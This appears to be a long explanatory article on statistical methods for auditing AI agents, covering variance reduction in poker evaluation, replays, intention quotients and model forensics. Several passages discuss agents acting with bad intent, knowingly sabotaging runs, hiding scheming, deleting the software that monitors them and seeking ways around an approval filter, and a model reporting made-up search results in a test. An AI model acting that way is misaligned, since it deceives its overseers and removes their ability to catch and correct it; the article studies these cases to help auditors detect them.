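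A rough calculation gives a similar result. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) ran a million hands between programs for the first version of their paper, and winnings had a standard deviation of about 26 chips, or 13 big blinds, per hand. The standard deviation of a total grows with the square root of the number of hands, so it is about 130 big blinds over 100 hands. If the Claudico match was similar, its 800 blocks of 100 hands gave a standard error of 130 ÷ √800 ≈ 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and the loss was about twice that.

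### Subtracting the luck that can be measured

The probability of each card in a poker hand is known, and someone reviewing the hand afterwards can see which cards came up. AIVAT, a method from Burch and colleagues, uses this information to remove part of the luck from the result. It needs a value function, which is a formula or program that estimates how much a position is worth. It also needs the strategy of at least one player, usually the AI agent, given as the probability of each action in each situation.

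The calculation for one hand goes as follows.

1. The evaluator replaces the agent's actual result with an average over all the private cards it could have held. Each possibility counts in proportion to how likely the agent was to hold those cards and play the same way. The opponent could not see the agent's cards and would have acted identically, so the evaluator does not need to know the opponent's strategy.
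2. For every card that came up, the evaluator adds the average estimated value over all the cards that could have come, minus the estimated value after the actual card. A lucky card therefore lowers the result and an unlucky one raises it.
3. The evaluator makes the same correction for the agent's own actions. Good poker players act partly at random so that nobody can predict them, and the random choice can itself be lucky.
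4. The sum of the average from step one and all the corrections is the agent's score for the hand.

A version for migrations needs only step two. Suppose a hosting company assigns each migration at random to an old server (20%) or a new one (80%). The auditor estimates that a fast migration is worth −$400 on an old server and $150 on a new one, for an average of $40. The auditor then adds a correction of $40 − (−$400) = $440 to the value of each migration on an old server, and $40 − $150 = −$110 to each on a new one. An outage on an old server counts as −$4,360 instead of −$4,800, and a success on a new one counts as $90 instead of $200.

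The corrections average zero:

(0.20 × $440) + (0.80 × −$110) = 0.

The corrections would still average zero if the auditor's estimates were wrong. With estimates of $0 and $100, for example, the corrections would be $80 and −$20, and the average would again be zero. This is why AIVAT is unbiased, meaning that its estimate is right on average, as long as the probabilities are correct. A bad value function removes less luck but does not favour either side. Burch and colleagues add that an agent cannot raise its estimated score by adapting its play to the method, which matters if the agent may be trying to look good.

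### How much luck AIVAT removes

The largest test used DeepStack, the first program to beat professionals at no-limit poker. The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 players from 17 countries and asked each to play 3,000 hands. Some stopped early, and together they played 44,852 hands. The table gives DeepStack's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with 95% confidence intervals.

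| Opponent | Chips won | After AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
| Phil Laak | 774 ± 677 | 212 ± 143 |
| Muskan Sethi | 2,144 ± 1,019 | 1,009 ± 184 |
| All 33 players | 492 ± 220 | 486 ± 40 |

Lesnoy finished slightly ahead in chips, but the corrected figure shows that DeepStack played better. Laak's heavy loss was mostly bad luck. Even the corrected figure for Sturc is too close to zero to tell who was stronger.

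Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so the same conclusion needed 44 times fewer hands. These figures are consistent because the number of hands needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, and 1 ÷ 0.15² ≈ 44. But the published intervals for all 33 players, ±220 without AIVAT and ±40 with it, imply a slightly smaller reduction of about 82%, or 30 times fewer hands. Burch and colleagues do not explain the difference.

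The saving was also smaller with a weaker value function. In the matches between programs, correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation by 18%. Averaging over the agent's possible cards as well brought the reduction to 38%, and the full method reached 69%. With a standard deviation of 130 big blinds per 100 hands, proving an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands would take about 580,000 hands. The full method would cut that to about 56,000.

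AIVAT can also adjust the wins and losses of whole matches. DeepStack won 14 of 28 matches, each played until one player had no chips left, so the raw estimate of its chance of winning was 50%, give or take 20 points. With each player's share of the chips as the value function, the AIVAT estimate was 59%, give or take 1.8 points.

An auditor of ordinary AI agents should expect much less. In the server example, the correction removes only about 6% of the variance. Most of the luck is in whether the chosen server then fails, and nobody can correct for that without a way to measure it. Office tasks don't have known odds as card games do, and some suppliers will not disclose how probable each of their agent's actions was.

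### Choosing the value function in advance

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that the value function does not depend on the results. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) demonstrates the effect of breaking this assumption. It uses an optimiser to adjust the value function based on 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus had already played against professionals.

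When the optimiser made the scores vary as little as possible, all 14 players, Pluribus included, appeared to win more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Players regard 100 as immense, and in poker one player's gain is another's loss, so they cannot all have won. Kim and Sandholm then had the optimiser aim for a particular verdict. For every player, it found one value function that proved they were winning and another that proved they were losing, with *p*-values below 10⁻⁶⁰ each time. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing but chance is at work.)

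They stress that the original analysis of Pluribus did not do this. But that analysis does show how much the correction can change a conclusion. Pluribus lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand in chips, with a standard error of 88, while the AIVAT correction estimated a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25. Other researchers do not have Pluribus's strategy, so they can correct only for the cards. Two such corrections gave −98 and −25, both with standard errors too large to rule out a win or a loss. The claim that Pluribus was better than its opponents therefore depends on information that only its developers have.

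Kim and Sandholm reduced the number of hands needed by a further 43% by giving less weight to the value function's less reliable estimates. This weighting can introduce bias if the weights are related to the results, but they estimated that the bias was small in this case.

An auditor who estimates the value of each situation after hearing about the outages has the same freedom as the optimiser, and hindsight bias will push the estimates in one direction. The auditor should record the estimates before anyone looks at a result.

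### Averaging out chance with replays

Replays are the nearest substitute for known odds, such as those of a deck of cards. AIVAT calculates the average of what could have happened, and replays estimate that average by running the situation repeatedly. The auditor can repeat the agent's decision or only the chance step that follows it.

Suppose the auditor replays the decision 20 times, and the agent picks the fast method in 14 runs and the slow one in the other six. At a 10% risk of an outage, the agent's policy in this situation is worth

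(0.70 × −$300) + (0.30 × $0) = −$210.

The original record contained a single result of −$4,800 or +$200, and either figure would have been a poor guide.

The auditor can repeat the chance step while keeping the choice fixed by running the fast migration on copies of the database. If 21 of 200 copies fail, the estimated risk is about 10.5%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 16%. This interval excludes the 2% in the supplier's manual, and the auditor doesn't have to wait for 200 real migrations. The test measures only the method's risk and gives no information about the agent. It works only if the copies can fail in the same ways as the real system, including under real traffic.

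Repetition is necessary even when the agent is supposed to be deterministic. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each choice of token. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most probable token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same programming task at this setting. The first 93 tokens were identical. The runs then differed by one token, followed different strategies and ended with opposite results. Half of the paired runs with this model had diverged by about token 32 at temperature zero and by token 9 at the normal setting.

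Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, measured how often a different draw changes the result. They used AgentClinic, a simulation in which a model plays a doctor who questions a patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. For each of four models, they chose 20 cases that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, with ten runs of each. They then restored each run to the point just before the diagnosis and had the model diagnose the patient ten more times, for a total of 2,000 new diagnoses per model.

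| Model | Runs where all ten new diagnoses got the same grade | Runs where between 20% and 80% were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

For GPT-5-mini, a third of the runs were close to a coin toss at the last step, after the model had collected all its evidence. Marking such a run right or wrong discards information. If seven of ten new diagnoses from the same evidence are correct, 0.7 is a better score for the run than the 0 or 1 it happened to get. Gill and colleagues also calculated that, for the three older models, someone who knew each run's exact odds of success would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure only 89% to 95% of the time. Even a perfect reading of the record would therefore leave some results unexplained.

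These models are probably more stable on ordinary work than these figures suggest, because Gill and colleagues deliberately chose cases with mixed results. But the figures also leave out some instability, because the interview stayed fixed and luck in choosing the questions did not count. The problem may shrink with stronger models, given GPT-5.6-Terra's 95%, but one model on one benchmark is weak evidence for that.

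Replays do not replace new cases. If an auditor replays each of *m* cases *k* times, the variance of the overall average is

(variance between cases + variance within a case ÷ *k*) ÷ *m*.

More replays shrink only the second term. Replaying one migration a thousand times gives a precise estimate for that migration but almost no information about how the agent would treat the next database.

### Cases that someone opened because they failed

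The tests so far assume that the auditor has a count of all decisions, or of a random sample of them. An auditor who has only the files on four outages cannot use them, because four outages in 65 migrations justify a flag, but a sound agent causes four in 200 on average. The auditor has to get the total from the system's logs, not from the incident reports.

Selection can also affect when the count begins. Suppose a company ignores an agent until it causes an outage, then starts Wald's test and includes that outage. The score begins at 1.61, more than halfway to the limit, and a sound agent's chance of a false alarm rises from about 3% to about 17%. The count should begin with the first migration after the outage that prompted the investigation. The auditor can still include that outage in the starting estimate for Bayes' rule, as long as it is counted only once.

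### Many agents at once

A sound agent has a 4.1% chance of causing four or more outages in 65 migrations, so a company that tests 20 sound agents this way has a 57% chance of flagging at least one. If the company then investigates and reports only the worst agent's record, the evidence against that agent looks much stronger than it is.

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted rate of false alarms by the number of tests. With twenty agents and an overall rate of 5%, each agent's test is allowed a rate of 0.25%, and the sample-size formula then requires about 95 migrations per agent instead of 60. With hundreds of agents, the correction becomes too strict to be useful. Another approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. Gill and colleagues set this limit at 5% when they tested which AgentClinic cases depended on ordering medical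 tests. For GPT-5-mini, they ran 150 comparisons and found a reliable drop in 26 cases.

The share of wrong flags depends on how many agents are unsound. If ten of 100 agents are unsound, the test with 65 migrations catches nine of them and, with a false-alarm rate of 4%, also flags about four of the 90 sound ones. Roughly three in ten flagged agents are therefore sound. If only one of the 100 were unsound, about four in five flags would be wrong.

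### Copies that make the same mistakes

Companies often run many copies of one model. If the model relies too readily on supplier manuals, every copy that reads the same wrong manual will make the same mistake, so 50 outages may provide little more information than one.

Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation. At 0, the result of one decision gives no information about the others in its group, and at 1, all the decisions in a group end the same way. For *n* decisions in groups of *m* with correlation *r*, the effective number of independent decisions is

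*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*].

A thousand decisions in groups of 50 with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore worth about 93:

1,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 1,000 ÷ 10.8 ≈ 93.

The auditor needs about 700 such decisions to match 65 independent ones. Adding more copies to the same groups hardly helps, because with a correlation of 0.2, a group of any size gives no more information than five independent decisions. Adding new databases, manuals and tasks helps much more.

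An auditor who ignores the correlation between migrations will raise many false alarms. A sound agent causes an average of 20 outages in 1,000 migrations, with a standard deviation of 14.5, so 30 outages are unremarkable. An auditor who treated the migrations as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 4.4 and find 30 outages alarming.

The correlation is hard to estimate because the auditor rarely knows in advance which decisions share a cause. A cautious auditor can treat all decisions that relied on the same document, prompt or tool as one group.

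### Model updates

A track record covers only one version of a system. When a supplier replaces the model, changes its instructions or gives it new tools, the old results may no longer apply. An agent that performs 20 migrations a month and gets a new model every two months will complete only 40 migrations with each model, which is short of the 65 needed.

Ignoring the update is worse, because the old version's good record can hide the new version's fault. Suppose an agent completes 50 migrations with a 2% risk of an outage on each, and then an update raises the risk to 10% for the last 15. The expected total is 2.5 outages, and the chance of reaching four is 24%, so a test that requires four outages would miss the fault about three times in four.

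It is safest to restart the count at each update, so the record needs to include the model version. If the principal has kept snapshots of past decisions, the auditor doesn't have to wait for new ones to accumulate, and can run the new version on all the snapshots in a day and compare its choices with the old version's. These runs have the same limits as other replays, but they can reveal a sudden preference for the fast method before it causes an outage.

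### What a positive test shows

A flag is evidence that the agent's decisions fail more often than a sound policy's would. Before blaming the policy, the auditor has to check whether the work got harder, for instance because the company moved its oldest databases last. The best way to check is to compare the agent with other agents on the same databases.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of outages. Exactly four outages in 65 migrations are only 3.5 times as probable at a 10% failure rate as at 2%, so an auditor who began 90% sure that the policy was sound should still be 72% sure. Exactly six are about 100 times as probable at the higher rate, and should leave the same auditor only 8% sure.

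A count of outages cannot show the motive, however high it is. The encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test* mentions that Wald's test, applied to doctors' records, could have identified the British doctor Harold Shipman as a murderer earlier. The test could only have shown that too many of his patients were dying. Investigators would still have needed other evidence, such as what drugs he had given, to distinguish murder from incompetence.

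The same holds for the migration agent. After six outages, the auditor's estimate of the chance of an honest mistake rises from 6% to 55%, and the estimate for bad intent rises from 4% to 37%, so an honest mistake is still one and a half times as likely as bad intent.

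## Testing from behaviour whether the harm was aimed at

An auditor can learn more about an agent's aim by comparing what it did with what it could have done than by counting outages. A driver who hit a pedestrian he could easily have avoided looks more suspicious than one who could hardly have avoided the collision.

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) turned this comparison into a calculation. The method works from behaviour because systems that learn from data don't store their intentions explicitly. Some older AI programs did, so an investigator could look them up in the code.

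### Scope of agency and the intention quotient

The investigator first builds a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent acting in an uncertain world. It has three parts:

- a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment
- a set of actions
- a transition function *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The harm is a set of states, such as all those in which the car has hit the pedestrian.

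For any state *s*, software then calculates the probability of the harm occurring under three policies. *P*max(*s*) is the probability under the policy most likely to cause the harm, *P*min(*s*) under the policy least likely to cause it, and *P*agent(*s*) under the agent's own policy. The comparison includes only policies the investigator considers reasonable, because otherwise a policy of never moving the car would set the minimum.

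The scope of agency is the gap between the two extremes:

σ(*s*) = *P*max(*s*) − *P*min(*s*).

The intention quotient is the agent's position within that gap:

ρ(*s*) = (*P*agent(*s*) − *P*min(*s*)) ÷ (*P*max(*s*) − *P*min(*s*)).

Suppose that a driver approaching a crossing could reduce the chance of a collision to 0.01 or raise it to 0.60, so the scope of agency is 0.59. One driver's policy gives a chance of 0.05 and another's gives 0.55. Both hit the pedestrian. Their quotients are

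(0.05 − 0.01) ÷ 0.59 ≈ 0.07 and (0.55 − 0.01) ÷ 0.59 ≈ 0.92.

The driver at 0.07 did nearly everything possible to avoid the collision and was unlucky, while the driver at 0.92 did nearly everything possible to cause it. Neither quotient would have changed if the pedestrian had jumped clear, so at any given moment the quotient is free of outcome bias.

An agent with perfect knowledge that wanted the harm would score exactly 1. Real agents score lower even when they are aiming at something. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, gives three reasons: the agent's training may have stopped too early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have learned in a slightly different world. The method therefore uses thresholds. In the case study, if the scope of agency is at least 0.5, a quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence of intentional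 behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Any other result counts as too little evidence.

### From one moment to a whole incident

An incident is a sequence of states, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues call a trace. The scope of agency for a trace of *n* states is the plain average:

σ(trace) = [σ(*s*₁) + … + σ(*s*ₙ)] ÷ *n*.

The quotient for a trace is a weighted average, in which each moment counts in proportion to how much the agent could affect the harm:

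ρ(trace) = [σ(*s*₁)ρ(*s*₁) + … + σ(*s*ₙ)ρ(*s*ₙ)] ÷ [σ(*s*₁) + … + σ(*s*ₙ)].

Suppose the driver who scored 0.92 then reaches a patch of ice, where the scope of agency is only 0.05, and brakes hard enough to score 0.10. The plain average of the two quotients is 0.51, but the weighted average is

(0.59 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.59 + 0.05) ≈ 0.86.

Braking too late to help hardly improves the score. But the average scope of agency has fallen to 0.32, so the investigator needs more evidence before reaching a verdict.

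Investigators can get more evidence from counterfactual scenes, which are altered versions of the incident. An expert can propose them, for example by asking what would have happened if the road had been dry or the pedestrian had been visible earlier. A program can also generate them by varying chosen features of the scene within set ranges. A third method is to have a program search for similar states using a mathematical measure of distance. This takes the least expert work but a lot of computing, and it can be hard to explain why two states count as similar. The investigator adds scenes in batches and averages their scores until the result supports a verdict or the number of scenes reaches a limit.

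The thesis adds a definition of commitment, meant to distinguish steady pursuit of a goal from a single bad moment. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high as long as the outcome is possible but not nearly certain.

### The collision on a slippery road

The case study is a simulated street with a crossing. A parked truck hides the pedestrian from the car, and part of the road is slippery. The car travels at up to 5 metres per second and can brake, accelerate or coast. The pedestrian moves partly at random but prefers to use the crossing and avoid the car. The model has about 120,000 states. To keep the comparison fair, Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

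In the original collision, the first driver's quotient was 0.73, just under the threshold. The scope of agency was only 0.18, because even the best driver could have done little on that road with the truck in the way. The researchers then varied the slipperiness of the road, the driver's view and the pedestrian's caution. Across 21 scenes, including the original, the average scope of agency rose to 0.50 and the quotient to 0.84, high enough to judge the behaviour intentional. The calculation took about five minutes on an ordinary computer.

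They ran the same test on two other drivers. Cano Córdoba's thesis explains how each of the three was designed.

| Driver | Design | Scenes used | Scope of agency | Intention quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | Drives to the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Intentional |
| Reckless driver | Ignores where the pedestrian is | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Too little evidence |
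| Cautious driver | Drives carefully | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Non-intentional |

The scores match the designs, but this demonstrates the method without validating it. The thesis acknowledges that the first driver and the collision were made by hand for the experiment, and that nobody has yet compared the scores with people's judgements of intent. It describes the thresholds as arbitrary but reasonable, and recommends that the parties agree on them beforehand and set them higher where the standard of proof is higher, as in a criminal trial.

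The stopping rule is another weakness. An investigator who keeps adding scenes until a score crosses a threshold is more likely to reach a verdict by chance, as is an auditor who recalculates after every migration. Fixing the number of scenes and their ranges in advance would be safer.

### What the quotient can get wrong

The method requires an accurate model of the world and a full description of the agent's policy, and nobody has either for a language model working on a company's servers. An auditor could estimate *P*agent from replays, and could estimate the two extremes by running the same model on isolated copies of the servers, first with instructions to avoid an outage above all else and then with instructions to cause one. The estimates of the extremes would be rough, because some other policy might be safer or more harmful than the model's.

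The choice of comparison policies can also change the verdict. In the migration example, suppose the fast method has a 10% risk of an outage and the auditor compares only the fast and slow methods. The minimum risk is 0 and the maximum is 0.10, so any agent that picks the fast method scores 1, with a scope of agency of 0.10. If the auditor also includes a policy that destroys the database on purpose, the maximum and the scope of agency both rise to 1, and an agent that picks the fast method scores 0.10. The verdict on the same behaviour then changes from "too little evidence" to "non-intentional".

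In either comparison, an agent that believed the risk was 2% gets the same score as one that knew it was 10%, because the calculation uses the actual odds and leaves out the agent's beliefs. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a self-driving car whose camera confuses 30 and 80 on speed signs. In a 30 km/h zone it accelerates to 80, so its behaviour counts as strong evidence that it intended to speed, though it is trying to obey the sign. Cano Córdoba defends the high score, arguing that other road users face the same danger either way. That is a fair reason to take the car off the road, but it doesn't help an engineer decide whether to repair the camera or retrain the driving software.

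A low score can mislead as well. According to the thesis, recklessness should show up as a quotient in the middle of the range, as it did for the reckless driver in the case study. That result depends on the street. An agent that ignores a harm will cause it only as often as its route happens to lead there. If the possible range is 0.01 to 0.60 and a reckless driver has a 0.10 chance of a collision, the quotient is

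(0.10 − 0.01) ÷ 0.59 ≈ 0.15,

which counts as non-intentional behaviour, even though the driver has made the collision ten times as likely as it needed to be.

In case three of the migration example, the agent acted with bad intent, but its quotient for outages would correctly be low because the outage was only a side effect. A low quotient therefore doesn't clear the agent, although a high one gives an auditor good reason to investigate.

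### Whether the errors favour the agent

An auditor can also check whether the agent's errors tend to raise its own score. They should not if the agent is honestly trying to do what its principal wants. For example, misreading a log might make a fast method look either safer or more dangerous than it is. If the agent earns a better score for speed and nearly all its misreadings make the fast method look safer, chance probably doesn't explain the pattern.

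Suppose that an auditor finds 20 errors and 16 of them favour the agent's score. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the probability of 16 or more would be

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2²⁰ = 6,196 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.006.

The numbers in brackets count the ways exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 errors could favour the agent. The result is also about 47 times as likely if 80% of the agent's errors favour its score as if half do.

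The assumption of an even split is wrong for many kinds of work. Forgetting a step usually saves time, so careless errors favour speed even when nobody rewards it. If 70% of honest errors save time, 16 or more out of 20 will do so about 24% of the time, which is unremarkable. The auditor can find a better baseline by giving the same tasks to agents that nobody scores on speed. The auditor can also replay the tasks with a different score, such as one that rewards low cost. If the errors then start to favour low cost, they follow the score, but if they still favour speed, the work itself is the likelier cause.

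The auditor has to sample errors from all the agent's decisions, not just from incident reports. An error that makes the agent choose the fast method may lead to an outage and an investigation, while an error that makes it choose the slow method costs the company $200 and causes no incident. Someone who collects errors from incident reports will therefore find mostly the first kind, even if the agent makes both equally often. Whoever identifies the errors also shouldn't know which kind benefits the agent, and twenty repeats of the same misreading should count as roughly one error.

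Errors that still go mostly in one direction after these checks don't prove bad intent, because training can bias an agent's errors without the agent knowing. Suppose an agent at first overestimates risks as often as it underestimates them. Training that rewards speed reinforces whatever the agent did in its fastest runs, including underestimating risks. After thousands of rounds, the agent underestimates risks most of the time but sincerely believes its estimates, so its errors are honest mistakes. The test of direction can therefore show that the errors have a systematic cause and that the scoring is a likely one, which gives the principal good reason to change the scoring, whatever the agent knew.

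### Consistent errors and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a broader question about errors: when AI systems fail, do they consistently pursue the wrong goal, or do they fail in a different way each time? They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

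The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included repairs to real software and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. On all the tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning tends to go with harder questions, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent.

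The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models got bigger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, while those on the hardest questions tended to become more random, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger of these models improved mainly by reducing bias, so a greater share of their remaining error was random.

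Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They think this makes research on reward hacking and badly chosen training goals relatively more important.

Critics doubt that the measurements support this conclusion. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, but that this is no reason to think it won't pursue goals against our interests. A rock would count as extremely coherent by the same measure. He also objects that the research more or less assumes there are no models that scheme and hide it.

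A short calculation supports the main objection. For software repairs, the researchers compared the tests that a model's code passed with a perfect result. If a model passes one test in 95% of runs, its error is 0.05, the sum of a squared bias of 0.05² = 0.0025 and a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Its error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, is 0.0475 ÷ 0.05 = 0.95. For a single pass-or-fail test, this share always equals the pass rate. An agent that knowingly sabotaged one run in 20 would produce the same figures, and 95% of its error would count as random.

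*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the evidence from the main experiment, which groups questions by how long models reason about them, also fits other conclusions. The comparison of attempts at the same question only partly answers this objection, since a model may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic observation but argues that "incoherence" combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes.

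Splitting errors into consistent and random ones doesn't let an auditor separate mistakes from bad intent. An agent that always trusts an out-of-date manual makes a consistent mistake, while one that knowingly breaks a rule in only some runs has a large random error. The split is still useful because it shows which errors will recur and which ones the principal could reduce by combining several attempts. In one test with o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced the variance roughly in proportion to their number and left the bias unchanged. Averaging seldom works for actions on a live database, because the agent can't take them several times and average the results.

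The researchers also describe a limit that affects the test of direction. They divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's behaviour and its training goal, and one between that goal and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was small in their tasks, but they worry that where it isn't small, it would dominate the errors of very capable models. An agent scored on speed by a principal who cares about cost has such a gap, so the finding that errors are mostly random may not apply to it.

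### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

The quotient and the test of direction both rely on assumptions about how the agent thinks. The quotient is evidence of intent only if the agent knows the odds and plans reasonably well. The test of direction assumes that we know how honest errors would be distributed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

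They were asking how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics is the same when people watch an AI system. They describe an agent by two things:

- a reward function *R*, which assigns a value to each action in each state and represents what the agent wants
- a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs.

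The agent's policy is π = *p*(*R*). An observer sees only π and tries to work out *p* and *R*.

The theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner produces π when given *R*. To prove this, let *p* be a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Then *p*(*R*) = π for every *R*, so the behaviour is compatible with any goal. Watching the agent for longer doesn't narrow down its goal, because the theorem holds even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state.

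One might reply that a planner that ignores its goal is absurd, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't solve the problem either. Take the true pair, *p* and *R*. Now define a planner −*p* that reverses the sign of any reward function it receives and then plans as *p* would. If we give it the reversed reward function −*R*, it turns this back into *R* and produces the same policy:

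−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

An agent that wants to protect the database and plans well behaves exactly like one that wants to destroy it but plans as if it had the opposite goal. If we measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, the two are almost equally simple, because the second, false explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs. A planner that ignores its goal is also among the simplest explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that the explanations people find reasonable are more complicated than these because they have to specify each of the agent's biases. The results depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a strange language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

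Any auditor would reject the idea that a careful agent is really a vandal who always does the opposite of what it intends. They would reject it because of what we already believe about how agents work, since the agent's behaviour fits both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They think people share many of them, which would explain why we often agree about one another's motives. It is less clear that the same assumptions hold for AI systems, whose abilities and blind spots differ from ours.

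The theorem matters most in practice when several explanations are plausible, as with the false belief, the misplaced decimal point and the pursuit of a speed score in the migration example. To choose among them, the auditor needs either evidence about what the agent knew, such as which files it opened, or an assumption about what it wanted.

### What added assumptions make possible

Bail judges in New York City decide whether to release defendants before trial, partly by predicting who will fail to appear in court. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used a few explicit assumptions to examine whether the judges make systematic mistakes in these predictions.

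Without further assumptions, we can't tell from the data whether the harm was aimed at. A judge who releases a risky defendant and detains a safe one may have misjudged the risks, treated the two cases differently on purpose, or noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the records. The data also don't show whether a detained defendant would have appeared in court if released.

Rambachan adds two assumptions. The first, an exclusion restriction, is that some facts about a defendant affect only the judge's estimate of the risk, not how much risk the judge is willing to accept. For example, a judge may accept less risk from defendants of one race, but a history of missed court dates matters only as a sign of risk. The second assumption limits what could be true of the detained defendants. It relies on the court assigning cases to judges almost at random, so that different judges see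 similar defendants.

An invented example shows how the limit works. Among defendants of one race with clean records, a lenient judge releases 95%, and 10% of those fail to appear. Even if all the others would have failed to appear, the rate for the whole group could be at most

(0.95 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 1) = 14.5%.

A stricter judge releases 60% of similar defendants, and 8% of those fail to appear. The failure rate among the 40% that this judge detains can therefore be at most

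(14.5% − 0.60 × 8%) ÷ 0.40 ≈ 24%.

Now suppose that the strict judge also releases some defendants of the same race who have often missed court dates, and that 40% of them fail to appear. If the judge predicted risk accurately and applied one cutoff to everyone in this group, each released defendant would be at or below the cutoff and each detained defendant at or above it. The averages would have to follow the same order:

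highest failure rate among those released ≤ cutoff ≤ lowest possible failure rate among those detained.

The lowest rate is at most 24%, so the cutoff would have to be both at least 40% and at most 24%, which is impossible. This holds whatever the judge noticed about each defendant, so private information can't explain the judge's choices either. Rambachan calls this a misranking.

Using data from 2008 to 2013, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic prediction mistakes. These judges' risk estimates differ too little between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. This conclusion depends on the study's assumptions. If judges treat a history of missed court dates as a reason in itself for harshness or leniency, an apparent mistake could be a preference.

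An auditor could apply the same test to an agent that chooses between fast and slow migrations. Suppose it uses the fast method on databases where 9% of fast migrations fail, and the slow method on others where the fast one would fail at most 3% of the time. If an outage does the same harm in both groups, no single attitude to risk explains these choices. The agent has misjudged the odds, unless something else makes the fast method more attractive for the riskier databases. A speed score that gives extra credit for large databases would do that if the large ones were also riskier. The exclusion restriction assumes there is no such motive, so an auditor looking for bad intent can't just assume the restriction holds.

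The auditor has two advantages over someone studying judges. The auditor can fill the gap in the data by running the fast method on copies of the databases that the agent migrated slowly, and so rely less on limits based on what other agents did. The auditor can also test the assumption about motive by replaying the choices without the speed score. If the misranking disappears, the score probably caused it, though the agent may not have known this. If the misranking remains, it is more likely that the agent misjudged the risk.

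## Investigating one incident: mistaken belief or knowing violation

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits what anyone can learn by watching an agent. After an AI incident, though, an investigator with a good enough record can also replay the decision with one thing changed and see whether the agent acts differently. Giving the agent the correct information should stop the action if it acted on a false belief, but should make little difference if it knew what it was doing.

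Researchers call this kind of investigation model forensics. *Model Incrimination* (2026), by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, sets out a procedure for it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, by the same group, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes the software monitoring it. A simple filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them would probably stop a confused agent, but an agent that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

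### Reading, predicting and replaying

The investigator starts by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. This is weak evidence of a motive but a good source of possible explanations, including some the investigator would not have thought of. In one test, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planted false and defamatory material about itself in the search results it gave to Claude Opus 4.5. The model reported made-up results instead, which looked deceptive. A closer look suggested that the model had mistaken the planted text for a prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads) and had been trained to ignore such attacks.

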